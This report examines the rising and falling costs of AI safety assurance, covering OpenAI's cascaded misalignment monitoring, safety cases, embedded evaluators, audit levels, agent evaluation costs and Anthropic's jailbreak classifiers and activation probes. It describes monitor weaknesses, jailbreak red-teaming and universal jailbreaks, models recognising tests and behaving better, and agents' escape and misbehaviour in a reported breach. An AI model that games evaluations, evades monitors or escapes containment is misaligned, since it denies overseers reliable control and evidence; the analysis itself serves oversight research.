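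The new system is a cascade of checks, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described in October. Detectors screen everything by reading the model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer examines what they flag. Cases that remain suspicious go to an investigative agent and then to a further automated investigation before people respond. The AI reviewer may have absorbed the monitor that OpenAI was using in March. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside test found a number of weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before these changes.

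### What the 20% measures

The overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", not of all the company's computing. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce output, so the base excludes the computing that adjusts a model's parameters during training. It also excludes any inference that OpenAI does not monitor.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing, 30 of them for monitored inference, and monitoring adds six units, or 6%. At the same rate, monitoring 60 units would add 12, and monitoring all 100 would add only 20. Wider coverage can raise the assurance share for several years, but only until the developer monitors everything. After that, the share rises only if the monitoring becomes more thorough.

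OpenAI warns that the cost varies substantially between kinds of work, so the figure is a poor guide to what another company would pay. The figure also leaves out staff time and delays.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a remark quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. If OpenAI took that computing from other work, assurance's share of its computing probably rose in the summer of 2026, though a single rise would not amount to compounding.

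### Written arguments for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* explains that aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines that would require the company to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

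*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. A document explains how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of staff then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. A run also pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alarm in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

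The dissenting report and the leaders' review are new layers. They need little computing but take up senior staff's time, and a veto could delay a very expensive run. A written argument could also help a developer shorten its list of checks. If it links each evaluation to the claim it supports, staff can see which evaluations support none. But the procedure asks the dissenting reviewer to look for dangers the team has missed, and nobody is assigned to look for checks the team could drop.

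In December 2026 OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment: static evaluations (fixed sets of tests), monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing (stress tests). Each can find failures that the others miss, which is a good argument for keeping all three. A model may recognise a fixed test and behave better than usual, while monitoring shows how it behaves during real work. But monitoring finds only the failures that occur, so stress tests are useful for provoking rare ones.

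Most of these checks already existed, though. OpenAI had been running evaluations and monitors for years and was now explaining how they fit together. A document it published two weeks earlier had covered many of the same safeguards. Anyone who treats each publication as adding new checks will count the same monitor several times.

### Risk reports and resident evaluators at Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR then sent David Rein to spend three weeks attacking some of the monitoring and security systems the report described (METR 2026). He found several weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the report's main claims, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The report probably made his work easier, because it gave him specific claims to test.

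METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside several companies could have begun operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR reused findings from an embedded red-teaming exercise and also drew on its own evaluations and information from the companies. When one check supplies evidence for another, the two cost less together than if each were done from scratch.

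Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the work had begun.

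Amodei's two reasons for acting were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had been its own. An accident at one company can therefore lead its competitors to add checks, much as a malpractice report leads a doctor's colleagues to order more scans.

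Resident evaluators could eventually replace short visits, since they would not have to learn a company's systems from scratch each time, but it is too early to tell whether they will. The pool of qualified people also seems small, since the same person, Rein, worked on the outside tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. His experience at one company presumably helped him at the other, but a weakness he overlooks could go unnoticed at both.

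In November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable AI. The wait gives evaluators time to study the model before it helps build its successor, though it isn't itself a test. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one.

A fixed wait takes up a larger share of the time between models as development speeds up. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 14-day wait is about 8% of the time until the next one. If it produces one every month, the wait is nearly half. The same rule can therefore slow research more each year, even if the company never lengthens the wait or adds a check.

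### What governments now require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set and assess capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. METR quotes both texts, and much of their content resembles the voluntary policies, so the extra cost is smaller for a company that already had a policy than for one starting from nothing.

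Legal duties can still make a list of checks grow. The Code requires at least one risk tier above the one the model has reached, so whenever a model reaches the highest tier, the developer must define another and find a way to measure it. The law also makes checks more awkward to remove, because Senate Bill 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. Previously, a developer could drop a promise without comment.

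In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It uses the single term "systemic risk" for the dangers that each law defines separately, so one document can serve both laws. But the Preparedness Framework remains in force, so OpenAI now maintains two frameworks instead of one.

The US government also wants to examine models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving it access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Checks that cost the same to run can cause very different delays, depending on when they happen. Government testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside the developer's own evaluations, but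 it could add a month if it starts only after they finish.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they described the levels as follows.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
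|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | One AI system and a limited number of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to key systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any concern | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
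| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including training data and hardware, with surprise inspections | Very little | Possibly late 2027 |

Each higher level of access lets an auditor examine everything available at the lower levels and more. Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with each level, partly because deeper audits take up more of the company's capacity. They advise using the expensive levels only for the most serious risks.

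At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's own evaluations to check whether the developer ran them badly or published only the flattering results. These repeat tests will probably reveal few new failures in the model, so judging audits only by the model failures they find will undervalue them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. It warns that fully repeating internal assessments takes substantial time and computing. Its members would bear much of that burden, so they have an interest in keeping expectations modest, but the warning is plausible. The Forum also mentions outsiders who supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods. These assessors can be substitutes, because they do work the developer would otherwise do itself.

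### What developers have dropped

OpenAI most clearly removed a check in April 2025, when it released the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, tracked how well models could persuade people, alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. The second version no longer requires OpenAI to evaluate persuasion, though OpenAI could still test it. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for models and users. The new version also reduced the number of risk levels from four to two.

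Developers also retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems it had helped to create in 2024, partly to track how well models could act on their own. Scores were high, many of the remaining problems were faulty, and models appeared to have seen some answers during training. OpenAI recommended a harder set of problems instead. Replacing a test in this way does not necessarily save money, since a harder test often costs more to run.

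A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can reassure a developer that a model is not dangerous. Once models score near the maximum, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger and has to find a harder one. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this point on the company's existing hacking evaluations. A developer may keep running the old test as an easy way to compare new models with earlier ones, so it stays on the list of checks even though it no longer helps rule out danger.

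Commitments can also weaken. Anthropic's original policy promised to stop training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. The February 2026 version made this promise much more conditional and introduced regular risk reports. This lengthened Anthropic's list of checks but reduced the largest potential cost, because stopping training could have been far more expensive than reporting.

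A check can also become less useful while it is still in use. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. Developers would then need other kinds of monitor, and would probably keep the old ones for the problems they still catch.

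### The record from 2023 to December 2026

The table lists the main changes in order. "None announced" means only that the developer did not name any older check it had dropped.

| Date | Change | What prompted it | What it dropped or replaced | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Safety policies with capability thresholds | Expected dangers | None announced | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Policy revision | A category of evaluation | None |
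| 2025–2026 | EU Code and Senate Bill 53 | Legislation | None announced | None |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires a programming test | High scores and faulty questions | The old test, for a harder one | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic begins regular risk reports | Policy revision | A firmer promise to stop training | None |
| By March 2026 | OpenAI monitors coding agents after each session | Growing use of agents | None announced | None |
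| March 2026 | METR tests Anthropic's monitoring | Claims in a risk report | None announced | Three weeks of one person's time |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI adds evaluations and a session monitor | Failures during internal use | None announced | Suspended access, with no figure |
| June 2026 | US government seeks access before release | Executive order | None announced | Up to 30 days |
| August 2026 | OpenAI expands monitoring and adds stages | Hugging Face breach and Astra | Perhaps the March monitor | About 20% of monitored inference |
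| September 2026 | OpenAI drafts rules for safety documents before frontier training | More capable models | None announced | None |
| From September 2026 | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Faster progress and the Hugging Face breach | None announced | None |
| November 2026 | Anthropic waits before using a new model in research | AI speeding up its own development | None announced | 14 days per model |
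| December 2026 | OpenAI admits embedded assessors | Wish for outside scrutiny | None announced | Six weeks on site for one assessor |

Only three of these fourteen changes clearly dropped or relaxed something, which suggests that frontier developers have mostly added checks so far. But companies have much more reason to publicise a new safeguard than the end of an old one. Suppose a developer adds ten checks in a year and retires eight, but announces only nine of the additions and one of the removals. Outsiders will think it has eight more checks than before, when it has two more.

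The record is also more detailed for OpenAI than for other companies, because OpenAI published more after its incidents. A developer that disclosed less would appear to have fewer checks and lower costs. Much of the growth in checks happened within a few months of 2026, after two alarming events. That growth could be the start of a lasting trend or a single large correction by companies that had previously checked too little.

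Hardly any of the published costs can be compared with total spending, so they don't show whether assurance takes a larger share each year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify the figures. The proposal is meant to verify that companies are slowing down, but it includes a separate category for the classifiers that check for misuse, which take 4% of all computing in an invented example. A few years of real figures would show whether monitoring is taking a growing share of computing, though they would leave out staff time and delays.

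## Why a single evaluation is becoming more expensive

A developer's assurance costs can rise even in a year when it adds no checks, because evaluating a frontier model costs far more than it did when models only answered questions. But any given level of AI ability is quickly becoming cheaper to use, so the cost of running an evaluation depends largely on whether the evaluation gets harder as models improve.

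### From answering questions to doing tasks

Developers used to test models mainly with sets of questions. The model answers each question, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. At Claude Opus 4.1's prices of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, a 200-token question with a 400-token answer costs about 3 cents.

An agent is given a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, repeating this for hundreds of steps. At each step the model reprocesses the record of all earlier steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model has processed about 5 million tokens by step 100, although the record is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers charge less for reprocessed tokens, but the total cost still grows much faster than the number of steps. The evaluator also has to supply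 the files, tools and computers the agent uses.

Longer tasks need more tokens. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. These are rough orders of magnitude, and they rise faster than the curve AISI fitted to its data, in which tokens grow at most in proportion to human working time.

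### Budgets large enough to show what a model can do

Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use on each attempt. If the cap is too low, the agent may fail because it ran out of tokens, and the evaluator will underestimate how dangerous the model is. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. No model AISI tested could complete the attack with a cap below 30 million tokens.

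In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model's success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about five percentage points per doubling, so gaining another five would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

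A larger token budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five public tests. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics and on a set of expert-level questions, but by less than one point on medical questions. An evaluator has to pay for some long runs to find out whether a larger budget makes a difference on a given test. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's. However, one long run also gives the result for every smaller budget, because the evaluator can see when the agent succeeded.

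### Why one run is not enough

An agent can make a mistake early in one run and avoid it in the next, so its results vary more than answers to short questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it takes about 21 runs of each version to detect the benefit of one model upgrade in coding agents, and 39 to 113 runs to tell apart different agents that use the same model.

Variation between runs affects safety evaluations differently from product tests, because a customer wants an agent that succeeds every time, while an attacker may need it to succeed only once. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each run, all eight runs of an eight-run evaluation will fail about one time in six, and the evaluation will miss the ability.

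### What evaluations cost in 2026

The best public collection of prices is from the EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration on AI evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. Each run cost less than $2 on average, but the total covers only one pass through nine sets of tasks with nine models. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

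PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and running it on one agent costs about $9,500. Most of that is the agent's model use, at $400 per paper. Another model then grades the work against thousands of criteria for about $66 per paper, and a stronger grader would raise the grading cost to $830 per paper.

Most of these tests measure capability, not safety. The leaderboard covers programming, web browsing, science and customer service. But a test of hacking skill works much like a test of programming skill, and PaperBench is relevant to whether AI could improve itself, one of the dangers OpenAI's framework tracks. AISI has published a few prices for safety evaluations proper. Its runs of up to 50 million tokens on hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The security company Irregular, which ran similar tests, paid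 nearly $100 for some of its hardest runs. A run of The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The last two prices in the table multiply AISI's cost per run by the number of runs it typically makes.

| Evaluation of one model or agent | Number of attempts | Computing cost |
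|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 50 tasks, once each | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 tasks, once each | $8–2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 tasks, once each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research) | 20 papers, once each | About $9,500 |
| AISI's hacking tasks | 71 tasks, five times each | About $3,600 |
| AISI's The Last Ones | One task, ten times | About $850 |

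A serious hacking evaluation can cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. The cost rises when a developer tests for many dangers, in many versions of a model and with several ways of running it.

The wide ranges in the table come mainly from the choice of model and scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. Spending more does not reliably produce a better result. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. A safety evaluator wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it may have to pay to test the model with several scaffolds.

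### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers have cut the computing needed to run large question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. This works because many of the thousands of questions in such a set are redundant. Nearly every model gets the easy ones right, and models that answer one hard question correctly tend to answer similar ones correctly. In one case, 100 well-chosen questions could replace 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

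Agent tests usually contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there are fewer to remove, and each remaining task still needs a long run. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. Tasks that almost all agents or almost none can solve reveal little about which agent is better. This filter removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a 2- to 3.5-fold saving.

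That limit may not be permanent. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that running about 14 tasks from each of the leaderboard's nine tests would rank models acceptably for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running every task. This saving applies to ranking models across many kinds of task, not to measuring one particular skill.

Neither method is well suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous. A developer with a capability threshold needs the model's actual score, which a ranking doesn't provide. Ndzomga's shorter tests explained 90% of the variation in full scores under the easiest conditions, but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. His method also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability.

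Adding tasks improves a test's reliability only up to a limit. Hardy and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 to rate how reliably a test ranks the underlying models. They estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the rating by at most about 0.10. The remaining uncertainty comes from testing with too few scaffolds, and each additional scaffold requires a new set of runs.

Tests that involve training a model can hardly be shortened, because the evaluator can't learn how well a design trains without training it. The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, requires an evaluator to train a proposed model design on each dataset with five different settings. This takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400 in total. PaperBench has a cheaper version that leaves out running the code, but it tests only whether an agent can write the code for an experiment,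 not whether the experiment works.

### Experts, secure computers and unpublished flaws

Human experts can cost more than the computing used in an evaluation. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skill, compares agents with human experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost up to about $85,000, while running an agent through the test once costs $140–840 in computing. Evaluators can reuse the human results for many models, but they will need harder tasks once models clearly outperform the experts.

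Hacking evaluations also need secure computers, as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed. Engineers have to build and monitor these computers even if they run only a few tests on them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, this cost will rise with each generation of models.

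Making a hacking test harder can require buying unpublished software flaws, which are expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI for others, for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At that price, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1–2 million before any model attempted it. Each flaw would also lose its value for testing once it became public. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would avoid the purchase price but put other people's systems at risk.

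### When a model recognises the test

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research tested it and found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without "substantial further experiments", according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so evaluators have to make the test more realistic, look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, or study how its behaviour changes when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness separately in its assessment of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

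Suppose that in 80% of runs a model says it recognises the test, and the evaluator counts only the other runs. The evaluator then needs five times as many runs to collect the same amount of evidence. Even that may not be enough, because the model could have recognised the test in the counted runs without saying so.

### Several organisations running the same test

A developer tests its new model, a government institute tests it again, and academics and auditors may each repeat part of the work. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this duplication keeps evaluation costs high, because most organisations publish a final score without the detailed records others could reuse. They propose a shared format for those records, and estimate that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined.

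Some repetition is useful because agreement between two sets of tests is stronger evidence than either result alone. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separately tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. CAISI found them similar to those of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its shorter tasks. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from those that apply different methods.

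The institutes can also share the work, as they did when they jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Sharing is harder for private tests of dangerous abilities, because leaked tasks may end up in a model's training data.

### Cheaper AI, harder tests

The price of using AI, however, is falling rapidly. Cottier reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a given level of performance becomes 9 to 900 times cheaper each year. The range comes from data by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell 40-fold per year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites lower estimates, with yearly falls of about 24-fold and threefold on two mathematics tests.

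Falling prices quickly make a fixed test at a fixed level of ability cheaper to run. If prices fall ninefold a year, a test that costs $10,000 today will cost about $1,100 in one year and $120 in two. AISI found that on hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

An evaluator has to test the model it is worried about, such as a developer's new flagship, and cannot save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found almost no downward trend in the price per token of the most capable models. At a steady price per token, the same test costs less on the newest model only if that model uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six tests.

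Tests of frontier models are also getting harder. AISI had to keep a low token cap on its hacking tasks because the newest models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. It had earlier estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. If evaluators lengthen their tasks to keep up, AISI's curve implies that each run will need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens every year. The price per token would have to fall by 71–83% a year to cancel this out. Du finds that even the cheapest class of models takes about 13 months to halve in price. Newer models' greater efficiency should offset some of the increase, but probably not all.

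Rising costs therefore outweigh falling prices for a test that has to keep up with the frontier. The same *Price of Progress* study, quoted in a METR post on measuring agents' abilities, reports that "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure". Cottier sees the fall in prices as a reason to pay for these evaluations, because an ability that is expensive to use today will soon be cheap enough for many more people, including malicious ones.

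### Compared with the cost of training

These sums are small beside the cost of training a frontier model, which Ghosh and colleagues put at $50–100 million. Running the whole leaderboard eight times costs about $36,000 per model, or at most 0.07% of that. If a developer ran ten such sets of tests on each of ten versions of a model, the cost would be $3.6 million, or 4–7%. Cottier expects thorough and timely evaluation of frontier abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. *Apollo Research*, a copy of a post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that safety testing would add about a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6. That guess assumes $25 million of testing and at least $25 billion of training, so it mostly reflects how expensive its author expected training to become.

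If evaluation costs quadrupled every year while training costs doubled, evaluation's share would grow from 0.07% to more than 1% in four years. For small models, evaluation can already cost more than training. In one case, researchers released 2,464 intermediate versions of a family of small models so that others could study how training works. Evaluating every version could cost more than the original training.

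Outside evaluators don't have a large training budget beside which these costs look small. Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000, a large sum for a university group. Some outside evaluators also have to share limited access to a model and get only days to test it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers themselves had run 68% of the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests.

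## When a new check replaces an old one or makes it cheaper

A developer has to run a new flagship model to evaluate it, however much that costs. A monitor can be any program that detects the danger, including a small, cheap one, so monitoring costs can fall further than evaluation costs. In about a year, Anthropic cut the extra computing needed to guard its Claude models against one kind of misuse from 23.7% to roughly 1%. This is the strongest published evidence against the idea that assurance costs must compound.

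### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. This generation guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote rules for what is and isn't allowed, had Claude generate example conversations from them, and used the conversations to train two classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and one to read Claude's answer. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

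An earlier prototype was robust but impractical, because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. The improved version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to distinguish the increase in refusals from chance. Anthropic then challenged the public to break the system, which withstood their attempts for five days. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week, and four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions.

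*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced this system. An answer can look harmless without its question, so Anthropic first replaced the pair of classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads both. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the pair. Anthropic then arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade, which cut compute 5.4-fold. The final version uses a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal calculations, and needs less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

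The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
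| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's low vulnerability rate is based on a single vulnerability. Even if the system were no more robust than the cascade before it, red-teamers would have had about an even chance of finding at most one in that many attempts. The evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps is better, because red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three later systems together, less than half the first generation's rate. That comparison is loose, since Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

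Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table gives the first generation a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop just under a third. It also shows that the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade did. The drop in computation is much clearer than the drop in refusals.

If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, then based on the table, the exchange classifier would add about 36%, the cascade 6.6% and the final system 0.8%. The last figure is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which assumes the system guards Claude Opus 4. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

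### How a cascade saves money

If c1 and c2 are the costs of running the first and second stages of a cascade once, and p is the fraction of exchanges that the first stage passes on, then:

**Average cost per exchange = c1 + p × c2**

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything (0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43), and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that.

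Passing on half as many exchanges would lower the total cost only from 43% to 38%, while halving the cost of the first stage would lower the total to 27%. Once a cascade passes on only a small fraction of traffic, most of the remaining savings have to come from a cheaper first stage.

The cascade also accounts for less than half of the 5.4-fold saving. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier, which they built on a newer model and ran more efficiently. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat below the formula's 2.3, probably because the published figures are approximate. Much of the saving came from general progress in AI, which other developers can also use in their monitors.

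A cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would have caught. If each stage alone catches 95% of harmful exchanges and they miss independently, the two in sequence catch only about 90%. Anthropic reduced this loss by making the first stage oversensitive, which is acceptable because a false alarm there leads to a second look, not a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a cascade could do slightly better on a fixed set of examples than its more compute-intensive second stage alone, because the first stage screened out some of the second's false alarms. They warn that this may not hold against attackers, who can concentrate on fooling the weaker stage.

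### Reading the model's own calculations

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. The model uses them to compute what to write next, then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Developers set the weights by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

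The probe needs little compute because the guarded model has already done the difficult part of processing the text. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

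In Anthropic's final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In the formula, c1 is close to zero, so the system uses little more than 5.5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

Google DeepMind has had similar results with requests for help with hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they used only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Google now uses probes to protect Gemini.

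Those probes were harder to build than their running costs suggest. A probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that did nearly as well after training only on short ones. Their chosen probe missed 42% of attacks disguised by another AI model, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say neither approach solves the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

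A probe can also be more accurate than a separate monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe at the company Reflection AI, with a memory of earlier parts of the session. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, caught 72.7% by reading the text. The guarded model produced output only 0.6% more slowly, but the probe ran on an additional graphics chip. If the guarded model needed 16 chips, the extra chip would add about 6% to the hardware.

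Developers also have to train a new probe for each new model, because the activations differ. They can reuse the labelled conversations, which are probably the most expensive part. Reflection AI trained its probe on more than a million labelled passages.

### Replacement, cheaper delivery and addition

Anthropic's exchange classifier replaced two classifiers with one, but the cost rose by half. The cascade and the newer second-stage model did the same kind of check at lower cost. The probe then replaced the cascade's first stage and added a second kind of evidence to the final decision.

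The number of detectors went from two to one and back to two, while the relative cost rose from 100 to 150, then fell to 27.8 and then to 3.5. Someone who counted only detectors would have expected the cost to fall at the first step and end where it started.

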